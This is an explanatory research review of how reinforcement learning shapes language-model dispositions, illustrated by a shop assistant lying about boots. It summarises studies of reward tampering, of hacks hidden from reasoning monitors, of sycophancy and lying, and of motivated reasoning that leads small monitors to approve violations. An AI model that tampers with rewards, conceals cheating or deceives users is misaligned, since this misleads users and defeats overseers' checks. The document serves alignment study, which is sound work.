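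Heath also tested a trained model as the overseer. In his best run, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for MONA with a perfect overseer. That run had 1,536 training steps, whereas the original experiments had about a million. An agent that usually fails also has little opportunity to cheat, and Heath ran most configurations only once. The result shows how much less useful an agent might be with a weak overseer, but provides little evidence about whether a learned overseer would stay safe over longer training.

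### When the habit already exists

Removing a reward doesn't undo what a model has already learned, as the two-reply calculation showed. In real models, the habit may also have spread to situations that the developer never thinks to correct.

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), the reward-tampering experiment that Turner cites, shows how this can happen. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from agreeing with users' politics to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then let the model edit a copy of the code that calculated its reward, something they had never trained it to do.

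The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and hid the tampering in seven of them. Turner cites a lower count of 8 in 33,000. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. Adding standard training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to the series did not significantly change the rate.

The researchers next trained the model not to be sycophantic, which goes further than removing the reward for flattery. Tampering became much rarer but was still significantly more common than in the model that had never gone through the series. The correction evidently carried over to tampering, as the original habit had, but only partly.

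The experiment supports the disposition-centred account's claim that a model's history still matters after its rewards change, but it was highly artificial. The researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training, and gave it a private place to plan. The tampering rate is therefore weak evidence about today's assistants. The retraining result still suggests that if the shop corrects the answer about the boots after a year of training on thumbs-ups, it should also test for other things the assistant may have learned, such as hiding a failed order.

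### When a penalty catches only some of the behaviour

A developer may not be able to remove the reward for manipulation without losing useful feedback as well. The shop might therefore keep the thumbs-ups and subtract 0.5 whenever a filter detects deception. Suppose the filter catches "fully waterproof" 90% of the time, but catches "I've never heard a complaint about them in the rain" only 10% of the time. The expected rewards might then be:

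| Reply | Reward from ratings | Average penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Outright lie | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Misleading hint | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The outright lie now gets less reward than the honest reply, but the hint still gets 0.25 more. If the assistant chose only between the hint and the honest reply, and began by choosing the hint 1% of the time, it would choose the hint 50% of the time after about 430/η steps, where η is the learning rate. Something similar seems to have happened with the filtered booking assistant, which stopped hiding errors with false claims and began talking users out of their trips.

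The loan task in *MONA* shows how small such a gap can be. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries, and the model trained with ordinary RL incurred almost no penalties. Yet the model's decisions changed when the researchers changed only the nationality on an application. In one example, a Welsh teacher and an English teacher had identical finances, but the model's summary described the Welsh applicant's debt-to-income ratio as very low and the English applicant as having little money to spare.

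In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality, yet the model still conveyed it indirectly. The penalty may therefore not be what taught the model to hide what it was doing. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before RL, which influenced the strategies it explored. That earlier disposition may explain why the model used nationality covertly, although the objective explains why nationality affected its decisions at all.

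A training error at Google gives better evidence about the effect of a penalty. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The run was small and didn't contribute to Gemini 4 Argon or any other production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

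- Terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning.
- Signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the signs of hacking, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have increased from roughly 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have wrongly thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

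In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the fall in mentions. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty also caused the increase in hacking, since ordinary rewards for successful solutions could have done that.

Google cites the error as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. This policy keeps the reasoning more useful for finding problems, but developers still have to check what the model does, because even at the start of the run it left about one hack in nine unmentioned.

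## Can the same reward produce different dispositions?

Google's accidental penalty changed the reward. Several other experiments kept the same rewards or labels and changed only the instructions in the training prompts, and the trained models behaved differently. Most of these experiments involve cheating on programming tasks, but some involve sycophancy and lying to users.

### Training only on honest answers

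In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tried to produce a cheating model from data that contained no cheating. They used short programming problems that each had one incorrect test case. For example, a problem might ask for the smallest of three numbers but have a test that expects 20 for the numbers 10, 20 and 0. A model could pass that test only by special-casing it (writing code that returns the wrong answer for that particular input), which the researchers counted as a hack.

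1. They told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and said it wouldn't be rewarded otherwise. With this instruction, 28% of its answers were hacks.
2. They sampled ten answers to each problem, selected answers that weren't hacks, and filtered out any that remained. They also checked by hand, and found two or three hacks that an AI judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
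3. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the instruction.

The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the instruction in the examples, training on the same honest answers made hacking less common.

| Training answers | Instruction kept | Instruction removed |
|---|---|---|
| No hacks | Less hacking than before | More hacking than before |
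| Only hacks | More hacking than before | The most hacking |

Training on honest answers without the instruction produced nearly as much hacking as training on hacks with it. One reader called that comparison misleading because a model trained on hacks with the instruction may learn to hack only when told to. The comparison in the top row avoids this problem because the answers in both columns are honest.

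The most likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. In that reasoning, the model mentioned the test cases in half of the examples, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In the problem about the smallest number, the model considered working around the wrong test if necessary, then wrote correct code. Training on that example reinforced writing correct code, but also the habit of considering a workaround.

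A second possible cause is *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output that doesn't visibly show it. This works best when both started as the same model, so Azarbal and colleagues also trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's examples. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often, hacked less. But every model hacked more when trained on examples without the instruction than on examples with it, so subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation.

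The different directions make sense if models learned from the examples both to think about hacking and to write honest code. A model that already thinks about hacking would mostly learn to write honest code. Similarly, if the shop trained on honest answers with reasoning that included considering a lie, an assistant that had never considered lying might become less honest, while one that habitually lied might become more honest.

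The experiment is small, and it used supervised training on selected answers, not RL. The researchers found the effect in one kind of programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. They think this effect is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack.

*Steering RL training* found a much weaker version of the effect in an RL experiment. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it could appear to solve by overwriting the function that ran the tests. Without any countermeasure, the trained model hacked 79% of the time. When a perfect monitor removed hacks from the training data, hacking still rose to 0.9%, because the monitor let through correct solutions that also overwrote the test function, and training kept strengthening that habit. Penalising hacks instead of removing them kept the rate near zero. Training can therefore strengthen a habit that doesn't itself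 earn reward, but in this case the reward for hacking explained nearly all of it.

### Recontextualization

The perfect-labels experiment made a model worse by generating answers with an instruction to cheat and then removing it. *Recontextualization* reverses the contrast. Azarbal, Gillioz, Turner and others presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026, in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*. It works as follows:

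1. Choose a behaviour that the reward might strengthen by mistake, such as flattery.
2. Generate answers with an instruction that discourages the behaviour, or with no special instruction.
3. Score the answers with the usual reward.
4. Swap in a prompt that is more tolerant of the behaviour, and update the model as though it had been answering that prompt.
5. Repeat with the updated model.

The shop could generate answers with the instruction "be frank about faults", then replace that instruction with "keep the customer happy, even if you have to mislead them" when it trains the assistant on those answers. Training on honest answers would teach the assistant to stay honest even when it has permission to lie. If some of the answers were still dishonest, the assistant would learn to lie when it has permission, which is less harmful than learning to lie unprompted.

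To test the method on sycophancy, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with a reward that favoured both good answers and sycophantic ones. In each of three rounds, the model produced answers and learned from the highest-scoring ones. Half of the prompts gave it a chance to be sycophantic, and the rest were ordinary requests such as ideas for a baby shower.

Recontextualized training produced answers about as good as those from ordinary training, but less sycophantic. The best versions scored about 16.5 on the measure the researchers treated as their real goal, compared with 15.5 for ordinary training. In one successful version, the model generated answers under an instruction to avoid pandering to users' beliefs, then was trained on those answers with the plain prompt "You are an AI assistant." Neither prompt encouraged sycophancy, so this version's success may come largely from making the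 first instruction's effect permanent.

Training can reduce sycophancy even when the reward favours it, if an instruction to be frank makes sycophantic answers rare enough before selection. Suppose the shop trains on the best-rated sixteenth of its assistant's answers, false answers always get the best ratings, and the assistant starts out giving them 2% of the time. Selection multiplies their share by 16, so they make up 32% of the training examples. If an instruction to be frank cuts false answers twentyfold before selection, to 0.1%, they make up 1.6% of the examples. Training on those examples with the instruction removed lowers the assistant's rate from 2% to about 1.6%, and repeating the process lowers it to about 1.3%.

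But if the instruction cuts false answers only tenfold, the rate rises to 3.2% after one round and 5.1% after two. In this simplified calculation, the method works as long as the instruction suppresses lies more strongly than selection favours them. Three rounds with a small model don't show whether this would hold in long training runs, which the researchers list among their main uncertainties.

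They also tested lying directly. A lie detector that caught 70% of lies supplied the labels for a reward model. Undetected lies scored 2, true answers 1 and detected lies −1. Lies scored −0.1 on average, but the model could score highest by telling lies the detector missed. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct deceived users in 11% of its answers. Ordinary RL raised this rate by up to 49 percentage points. The rate instead fell by 1.7 points when the model was instructed to be honest while generating answers, then trained on those answers with a neutral prompt.

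With a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary RL reduced deception to 4.4%, while recontextualized training reduced it only to 6.0% and earned a lower true reward. So when the researchers could improve the reward, doing so worked better than changing the instructions. Improving the reward is harder for sycophancy, because the people who rate answers are themselves biased toward sycophantic ones.

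Recontextualization also made models worse at following instructions. With the weaker detector, accuracy on a standard instruction-following test fell from 68% to about 65% after ordinary training and to about 51% in the worst recontextualized run. A model that repeatedly trains on honest answers to requests for lies may learn to ignore requests.

The researchers had to choose which behaviour to discourage, but they didn't have to specify every form it might take. In a test where models could exploit flawed grading criteria, a general instruction to overfit to the criteria worked better than one naming the exact exploit. This would help with manipulation, which also takes many forms.

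### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting* also adds permission to the training prompts, but it trains the model on existing answers, including their bad behaviour. Two groups developed it at the same time and gave their papers the same main title.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest demonstration. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. The instruction was already enough to produce Spanish answers, so training put little pressure on the model to change its usual language.

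In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to four problems: code written only to pass the visible test, misleading patterns in restaurant reviews, toxic replies on Reddit, and sycophancy about maths. The method reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four without much loss of the skills they wanted to teach.

The sycophancy task is the most relevant. In the training data, a user proposed the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and the model praised the user, confirmed the answer and worked through the solution. The user was always right, so Gemma 2B Instruct could learn either to check the answer or simply to agree. After ordinary training, it often agreed with wrong answers too. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts made it do this less, but slightly lowered its accuracy.

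Wichers and colleagues explain the effect with a simple model of training:

change without the instruction = k × (level in the training answers − level the instruction already produces).

Here k measures how much of what the model learns with the instruction carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose 90% of the shop's training answers about the boots are false, the assistant starts out lying 2% of the time, and k is 1. Ordinary training would raise its lying rate to 90%. If an instruction already makes it lie 80% of the time, training adds only 10 points, so it ends up lying in 12% of ordinary conversations. If a weaker instruction makes it lie 30% of the time, training adds 60 points, so it ends up lying in 62% of them.

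The formula also predicts that if an instruction brings out a good trait along with the bad one, the model will learn less of both. In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, inoculating against playfulness also kept the model from learning empathy, though inoculating against brief answers still let it learn playfulness. A shop that trained its assistant with the instruction "please the customer at any cost" might likewise keep it from learning to be friendly.

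In most of their tests, instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour also protected better against learning it. The correlations ranged from 0.57 for the maths sycophancy to 0.90 for the reviews. But Wichers and colleagues report several failures and exceptions:

- Changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made the instruction against sycophancy much less effective.
- Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but not agreement with wrong answers. For the shop, this could mean an assistant that stops complimenting customers and still tells them the boots are waterproof.
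- Some instructions worked on a base model that didn't follow them before training, which the formula doesn't explain.
- Longer training weakened the protection in some early experiments.
- In two of six models, inoculation made the model more willing to misbehave when someone asked it to.

This last failure may be a particular problem for manipulation. A customer who writes "I've already told my wife they're waterproof, so just tell me I'm right" is giving the model something close to the training instruction. That might bring back the behaviour that the instruction had kept out of ordinary conversations.

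Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tried to prevent users from triggering the bad behaviour by typing the English instruction used in training. They taught each model a new vocabulary token that stood for the behaviour, used it in place of the instruction during training, then removed it so that no user could type it. In Qwen3.6-27B trained on reckless sports advice, this reduced misaligned answers from 32% to 0.1% when users typed the English instruction.

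It didn't work for sycophancy. These are the percentages of wrong answers about greatest common divisors that the models affirmed when nobody asked for agreement:

| Training | Qwen3.6-27B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 29.8 | 14.9 |
| English instruction, plus clean examples | 17.7 | 14.7 |
| English instruction, plus more varied clean examples | 20.1 | 14.8 |
| New token, plus more varied clean examples | 27.4 | 18.1 |

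The English instruction helped Qwen considerably but OLMo hardly at all. These results support inoculation against sycophancy less strongly than those from the much smaller Gemma model. Africa and Holmes also conclude that their token hides the harmful behaviour without removing it. Similarly, an inoculated model may have learned to lie as well as any other model, but not do so because the cue is absent.

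Telling a model beforehand that cheating is acceptable doesn't seem to prevent later cheating from causing wider misalignment. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), training on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good character did not protect a model from this effect.

### Inoculation during reinforcement learning

In supervised training, the prompt doesn't change the answers the model is trained on, but in RL the model writes its own answers, so an instruction to lie produces more lies for the reward to strengthen. Azarbal thinks this partly cancels the benefit of training with the instruction, which would explain why using the same instruction to lie for both generation and training didn't prevent deception in the lie-detector experiment. Recontextualization avoids the problem by adding the instruction that permits lying only after the model has answered.

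In Anthropic's RL experiments, a model trained with inoculation still hacked its tasks, but the hacking no longer led to misaligned behaviour elsewhere. In *Steering RL training*, inoculation gave only modest protection against hacking, and the results varied a lot between runs. Anthropic has nevertheless used the method in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training.

Recontextualization may have its own weakness. A model that lies after being told to be honest might reason "I know I'm not supposed to do this, but I'll do it anyway". Rewarding that answer could strengthen defiance as well as lying, whereas a model that lies on request is at least following instructions. Researchers haven't yet established which effect matters more.

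### Is it still the same objective?

A defender of the objective-centred account can reply that these methods do change the objective, because the objective is the average reward over the training prompts. But if every training prompt permits lying, an assistant that lies to everyone and one that lies only with permission earn the same reward. Both are optimal, so the objective doesn't determine how the assistant will treat an ordinary customer. Recontextualization departs even further from standard RL, because the policy gradient formula assumes that the answers were generated with the same prompt that the update uses.

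This reply is correct for inoculation, but it implies that behaviour in ordinary conversations depends on how the model generalises, which the disposition-centred account is meant to predict.

It works less well for the perfect-labels experiment. The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini with the same kind of prompt they had trained it on. A model that imitated the training examples perfectly would never have hacked, but GPT-4o-mini hacked more after training. Longer training might still have moved it towards perfect imitation, as one reader of the experiment predicted.

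### What did training reinforce?

Turner, who suggested the experiment, counts the result as a success for his 2022 argument that reward shapes a model's thinking and doesn't have to become its goal. In remarks published with *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, he says that most people had thought of RL as a sieve, or a carrot and stick, whereas he and Pope asked which computations a reward strengthens. He says this helped him predict that the research direction would be fruitful, though not the exact result.

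Critics objected that the idea wasn't new. Researchers had long discussed models that earn reward for the wrong reasons and then misbehave, and earlier experiments had already produced bad behaviour from perfect labels. Another reader thought the result follows from how policy gradients work, and credited shard theory mainly with explaining this to people who worry about AI safety.

The critics are right about the general idea, but in the earlier cases the learned habit itself earned reward. The CoinRun agent, for example, earned reward throughout training by running to the right-hand end. Thinking about special-casing didn't help GPT-4o-mini write honest code, yet training strengthened it because it was present when the model earned reward. The result therefore supports Turner's emphasis on what happens along the way to a reward, although it doesn't show that his theory was needed to predict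 it.

*RL generalization is controlled by why the policy took an action*, a reply in the online discussion, raises a more technical objection about what "reasons" means. It distinguishes the claim that the reasoning a model writes affects how it generalises from the claim that the internal computation behind those words does. The experiment tests only the first claim. Training makes certain words more likely through whatever change to the network is easiest, and that change may strengthen a different computation from the one that originally produced the words. The commenter still thinks the second claim is largely true.

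In his remarks, Turner quotes a claim he had already corrected, that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. The objection shows why the correction matters here, since rewarding an honest answer about the boots doesn't necessarily strengthen any concern for the customer that led to it.

Readers proposed training on the answers alone, or having another model rewrite the reasoning. If hacking then stopped rising, the written reasoning would be the likely cause of the earlier rise. Azarbal agrees that such tests would be valuable, but warns that much of any subliminal effect may also be transmitted through the reasoning, so removing the reasoning could eliminate both causes. She also cites work in which stricter filtering of the reasoning reduced misalignment without eliminating it. A shop that deleted every example in which its assistant considered lying might therefore reduce the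 problem but still pass some of it on.

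## Does trained honesty survive later training that rewards the opposite?

Suppose the shop first trains its assistant to be honest and then trains it on thumbs-ups, which reward the false answer about the boots. In the most direct experiment on such a conflict so far, character training slowed the learning of forbidden behaviour but didn't prevent it. Some good behaviour lasted in situations unlike those where breaking the rules earned reward.

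Khursheed and colleagues ran the experiment on gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. They use the term *opposing RL* for reinforcement learning that rewards a model for breaking rules it has already learned.

### Five rules

The constitution had five rules: never game an evaluation, be honest, avoid harm, be pro-America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. The original model didn't favor America or those cheeses, so the last two rules clearly show how much of the constitution a model has absorbed.

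The researchers trained the model on 25 million tokens of documents about the rules, then on about 5,000 example answers, some to maths and coding problems. They finished with 60 steps of RL, in which another model checked answers against the constitution. The trained models almost always chose a listed cheese and an American company. They also gave fewer harmful answers and cheated less on short writing tasks.

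Honesty improved less. On MASK, a test that pressures a model to tell someone something it believes is false, lying fell after the documents and examples but returned close to its original rate after the final stage. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether a model keeps its rules against harm and cheating than about whether it keeps newly learned honesty.

### Rewarding harmful answers

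One form of opposing RL rewarded the model for answering harmful requests presented in a particular way, while still discouraging harmful answers to plain requests. These are the shares of new requests of the rewarded kind that got a harmful answer:

| | Before | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Character-trained models | 1.4% or less | 60% | 85–91% |
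| Character-trained models, constitution still rewarded | 1.4% or less | 16–32% | 65% |

For the last row, a judge rewarded answers that followed the constitution but never scored the requests on which harmful answers earned reward. The judge's reward still slowed the change considerably. It also slowed the original model, which reached 67% after 60 steps.

When the researchers replaced the rewarded harmful requests with harmless ones, the character-trained models' rate of harmful answers rose only to about the original model's 8%, so most of the change came from the reward rather than from further training in general. A model trained without the constitution's rule against harm reached 59% after 60 steps on the harmful requests, about the same as the models trained with it. It had also rarely given harmful answers beforehand, so character training may have made the models more careful in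 general.

Character training lowered the starting rate, but this slowed the later training much less than the two-reply calculation predicts. If an answer that starts at 8% takes 60 steps to reach 82%, one that starts at 1.4% should take about 200 steps to reach 60%. The character-trained models took 60 steps. One likely reason is that the judge gave partial credit, so training could strengthen slightly harmful answers before fully harmful ones. The training method also compared 16 answers to each request, and methods of this kind usually give extra weight to a rare answer that scores well.

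### Finding a reason to break the rule

By the end of training, 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers followed written reasoning that contained an argument that the model's rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model. In one case, a character-trained model's reasoning described the item in question as "just a small weapon". The original model's reasoning often contained no justification.

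The character-trained models still retained their rules. In about 86% of their seriously harmful answers, the reasoning described the request as harmful or discussed whether to answer it, compared with 24% for the original model. Putting the constitution in the prompt lowered the rate of harmful answers in all 12 models tested this way, but most of the effect of the opposing RL remained.

This is the same kind of *motivated reasoning* that Williams and colleagues saw after training on gameable feedback. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found it with the stages reversed. They first trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with RL, then prompted it with a constitution that asked for the opposite behaviour. RL rewarded compliance with harmful requests in one setting, and in the other four it rewarded a harmless preference, such as taking a small payoff now over a larger one later.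 Over ten rounds of training, the models followed the constitution less and their reasoning became more motivated in every setting, so this can happen even when a model learns nothing harmful.

The prompts in the harmless settings may have encouraged motivated reasoning, because the model had to give the answer it thought correct before it worked through the constitution. When Howe and Carroll simply told models to follow the constitution, motivated reasoning usually still increased, though less smoothly.

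Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Howe and Carroll used an untrained copy of the same small model to check whether answers followed the constitution. It sometimes caught a violation when it saw only the answer, but approved the answer after reading the reasoning too. This became more common as the model's training went on. A more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake on at most two of about 60 examples. If the shop used a small monitor, it should also have the monitor judge the assistant's answers without the reasoning. Otherwise, reasoning such as "This customer mainly needs confidence before the trip" might lead the monitor to approve a lie about the boots.

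*RL creates split personas*, a post on LessWrong, suggests how a trained character and a rewarded habit can coexist. RL pushes a model toward a consistent character only where consistency helps with the task. When the character and the habit conflict, the model may find a way to interpret the bad action as what its developers wanted. The post also claims that Claude gets the most character training and does the worst motivated reasoning. That is the author's impression, but it fits the difference between 92% and 34%.

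### Rewarding cheating on code

Khursheed and colleagues also trained models on programming tasks from *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that the models could pass by cheating. They then tested the models on new problems whose tests contradicted the task, so the models could pass only by cheating. They instructed the models to stop and point out any faulty tests.

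On one set of these problems, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% after 50 steps of RL. One character-trained model reached 52% and another 13%. Results varied so much between repeated runs that the difference between the two character-trained models may be due to chance, but both had clearly learned to cheat.

The researchers mixed in questions about the constitution, which made up about a quarter of the text in each training step. Some concerned gaming a metric, but the models cheated on code as much as before. Ordinary safety examples similarly failed to stop a model from exploiting gullible users, and in both experiments the good examples came from different situations than the rewarded misbehaviour.

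On a second set of coding problems, monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' cheats than of the original model's. The gap mostly disappeared on the 70 problems where every model cheated. The character-trained models apparently cheated on problems where cheating was harder to spot, rather than disguising it better.

Khursheed and colleagues describe a related problem found by Colognese and Ward (2026), who gave models characters that approved of cheating, opposed it or were neutral, and then rewarded cheating. When models with anti-cheating characters learned to cheat anyway, they showed more motivated reasoning and more often left the cheating out of their reasoning. Colognese and Ward's title says that character training can both reduce reward hacking and make it harder to detect. If honesty training had the same effect on the shop's assistant, the assistant might lie less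 often, but the shop's checks might miss a larger share of its lies.

### What lasted

The character-trained models kept some of their good behaviour on tasks unlike those in the opposing RL. One test used short tasks, mostly writing, with an obvious way to game the grade, such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful". After RL that rewarded cheating on code, the character-trained models still gamed these tasks about half as often as the original model.

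Models that trained on the extra constitution questions gamed about 25% of the short tasks, compared with 37% for models that trained on ordinary chat instead. Like the short tasks, the constitution questions were single exchanges, which may be why they reduced gaming on those tasks but not cheating in long coding sessions.

After the RL that rewarded harmful answers, lying on MASK rose in the original model but barely changed in the character-trained ones. The results after training on code were less reassuring. The researchers compared the RL that rewarded cheating with RL on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, where the models couldn't pass by editing the tests. These are the rates of lying for two models with different versions of the constitution:

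| | Before | After cheating earned reward | After ordinary bug-fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules assigned by the constitution | 18.6% | 29.4% | 25.2% |
| Rules justified by American interests | 18.2% | 20.0% | 22.7% |

Training on the bug-fixing tasks didn't reward lying, yet both models lied more afterwards. The researchers trained each model on those tasks only once, so the exact figures may change if the experiment is repeated. Still, the shop can't assume that a model will stay honest just because its later training doesn't involve honesty.

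The two invented preferences also showed that traits can fade even when later training doesn't oppose them. The models' preference for the listed cheeses mostly survived both kinds of opposing RL, but their preference for American companies often declined, even when the researchers had replaced the harmful requests with harmless ones. With the harmless requests, the cheese preference stayed above 90%, while the preference for American companies ended between 19% and 89%.

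### Did the reasons for the rules matter?

The researchers wrote three versions of the constitution with the same five rules. One gave no reasons, one said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from American interests. When asked to explain a choice, the two models trained with reasons cited the ones they had learned. But opposing RL made all three models about equally harmful, and they justified their harmful answers in similar ways.

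The model with assigned rules did better than the others in only one experiment, in which the constitution judge scored only plain requests. Its harmful-answer rate reached 25–31% after 60 steps, compared with 45–58% for the model without reasons and 53–65% for the one that cited American interests. However, each version of the constitution went through character training only once.

These results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, who found that explaining rules made models much less likely to reinterpret them. But their test didn't involve RL that rewarded breaking the rules. Their explanations also described the values behind the rules, whereas the American version's reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, which doesn't explain what is wrong with hurting someone. An assistant that had learned "customers rely on what I tell them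 when they decide what to buy" might find it harder to argue that a comforting lie is acceptable, but nobody has tested such a reason against RL that rewards lying.

### How much conflicting training does it take?

Very little conflicting data can be enough to undo earlier training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models to assign ships to trade routes. During midtraining, the stage between ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained one model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit.

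Both models then learned from 8,192 example assignments in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. In tests where the two conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit model chose profit 92% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive reduced these rates to 13% and 46%.

The conflict was larger than the 2% figure suggests, because the other 98% of the examples fitted both motives equally well. Every example that could distinguish the motives therefore favoured the same one. The shop's training data would have the same structure. A correct answer about colour is honest and also pleases the customer, so a thousand such answers do little to preserve honesty when a few dozen lies about leaks are rewarded. When the researchers instead used 10% of examples to favour each motive, both motives still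 weakened.

After the conflicting examples, the model retained its knowledge of the charter's rules and stated a preference for them over profit about as often as before. But it now followed the charter less as the cost of doing so increased. A shop that asked its assistant about honesty could therefore get excellent answers from a model that had started to lie whenever the truth was likely to lose a thumbs-up.

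Baines and colleagues also trained a different model with RL instead of example assignments, using only tasks where both motives led to the same choice. RL weakened the charter's influence even though it never rewarded a violation. With examples, reading about the charter had raised charter-following by 34 percentage points over a control. With RL and no written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and the models mostly chose profit. When the model could reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose profit anyway.

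### When nobody rewards the opposite

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found a similar loss without any opposing reward. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and a second copy on documents about AIs that behave badly. They trained a third copy on neither set. All three then went through fine-tuning and RL on maths, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

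The documents still had the expected effect on multiple-choice questions about similar situations. In conversations, including a test of deception based on real ChatGPT traffic, the copies trained on stories about good and bad AIs did not differ consistently. When they acted as agents, the three copies behaved about equally well on average. The stories may have been too unlike these tests to have much effect even before RL, so the result doesn't show that RL erased a strong disposition.

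Other training has lasted better. Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues in which training against scheming lost only a little of its effect during further RL for capabilities. Neither this RL nor the RL that followed Kutasov and colleagues' training on Claude's constitution rewarded the opposite behaviour, which Khursheed and colleagues suggest may explain why the effects lasted.

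Demonstrations probably matter too. Baines and colleagues tested rules that the charter documents described but the later examples never demonstrated. Training on the charter documents raised compliance with these rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The improvement was smaller when the researchers removed demonstrations of the rules from the documents and left only descriptions. This is a reason for the shop to include many worked examples of admitting a fault alongside documents that praise honesty.

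### Can RL make good behaviour last?

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) used RL to reward traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and care about risks, in conversations that made up only 5% of the training data. The model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary RL on 44 of 53 tests, including tests of deception. Rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations produced no significant improvement, so the reward mattered, not just the subject of the conversations.

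They then trained the model to give bad medical advice. They compared it with a model that hadn't been through RL, and measured how far each fell on tests where a higher score is better:

| Test | Fall after RL on good traits | Fall without RL |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| General misalignment | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Questions about the model's alignment | 0.07 | 0.46 |
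| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.16 | 0.27 |

As in the experiments with gpt-oss-20b, earlier training gave little protection against the behaviour that the later training taught directly, but much more against other behaviours. As Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison can't show that rewarding good traits was responsible, because any large amount of RL might make a model harder to change.

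A comparison using prompts was fairer. When instructed to give poor medical guidance, the model with ordinary RL dropped from an average score of 0.395 to 0.144, while the model trained on good traits dropped less, from 0.455 to about 0.336. This is better evidence that the traits were robust, though an instruction is easier to resist than training that changes the model itself.

### Why was the change slowed but not stopped?

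On the objective-centred account, character training set the models' initial behaviour and the reward determined how it changed, which explains why the gap on harmful requests had nearly closed by 120 steps. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* takes a similar view of current models, attributing their misbehaviour mainly to poor RL incentives on tasks that are hard to check. It says that character training and similar techniques haven't overcome the problem in practice.

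The account also explains why rewarding the constitution only slowed the change. On the requests that the constitution judge didn't score, a harmful answer still earned more than a refusal. The result could be different if the honest reward covered the same conversations as the dishonest one. Suppose a lie about the boots earns 0.4 more than the truth from thumbs-ups, but the shop checks some of the answers against its records, and in those cases the truth earns 1 more than the lie. If it checks 20% of answers, lying still has an average advantage of

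0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.12.

Lying would then grow from 1% to 50% in about 900/η steps, where η is the learning rate, compared with 270/η without the checks. If the shop checked 30%, telling the truth would have a small average advantage and lying would become rarer. So continuing to reward honesty can delay or prevent its loss, depending on where and how often the reward applies.

The disposition-centred account is more useful for predicting what happens outside the rewarded situations. The rewards for cheating on code didn't determine how the models would write thank-you notes, where their earlier training still made a large difference. That training also affected how they misbehaved, since models that had learned rules found reasons to set them aside. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) suggests that reward strengthens both an action and the motive behind it, and that both carry over to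 other situations according to how similar those are. If so, training that made the assistant lie about boots would put its honesty about tents at greater risk than its honesty about refunds.

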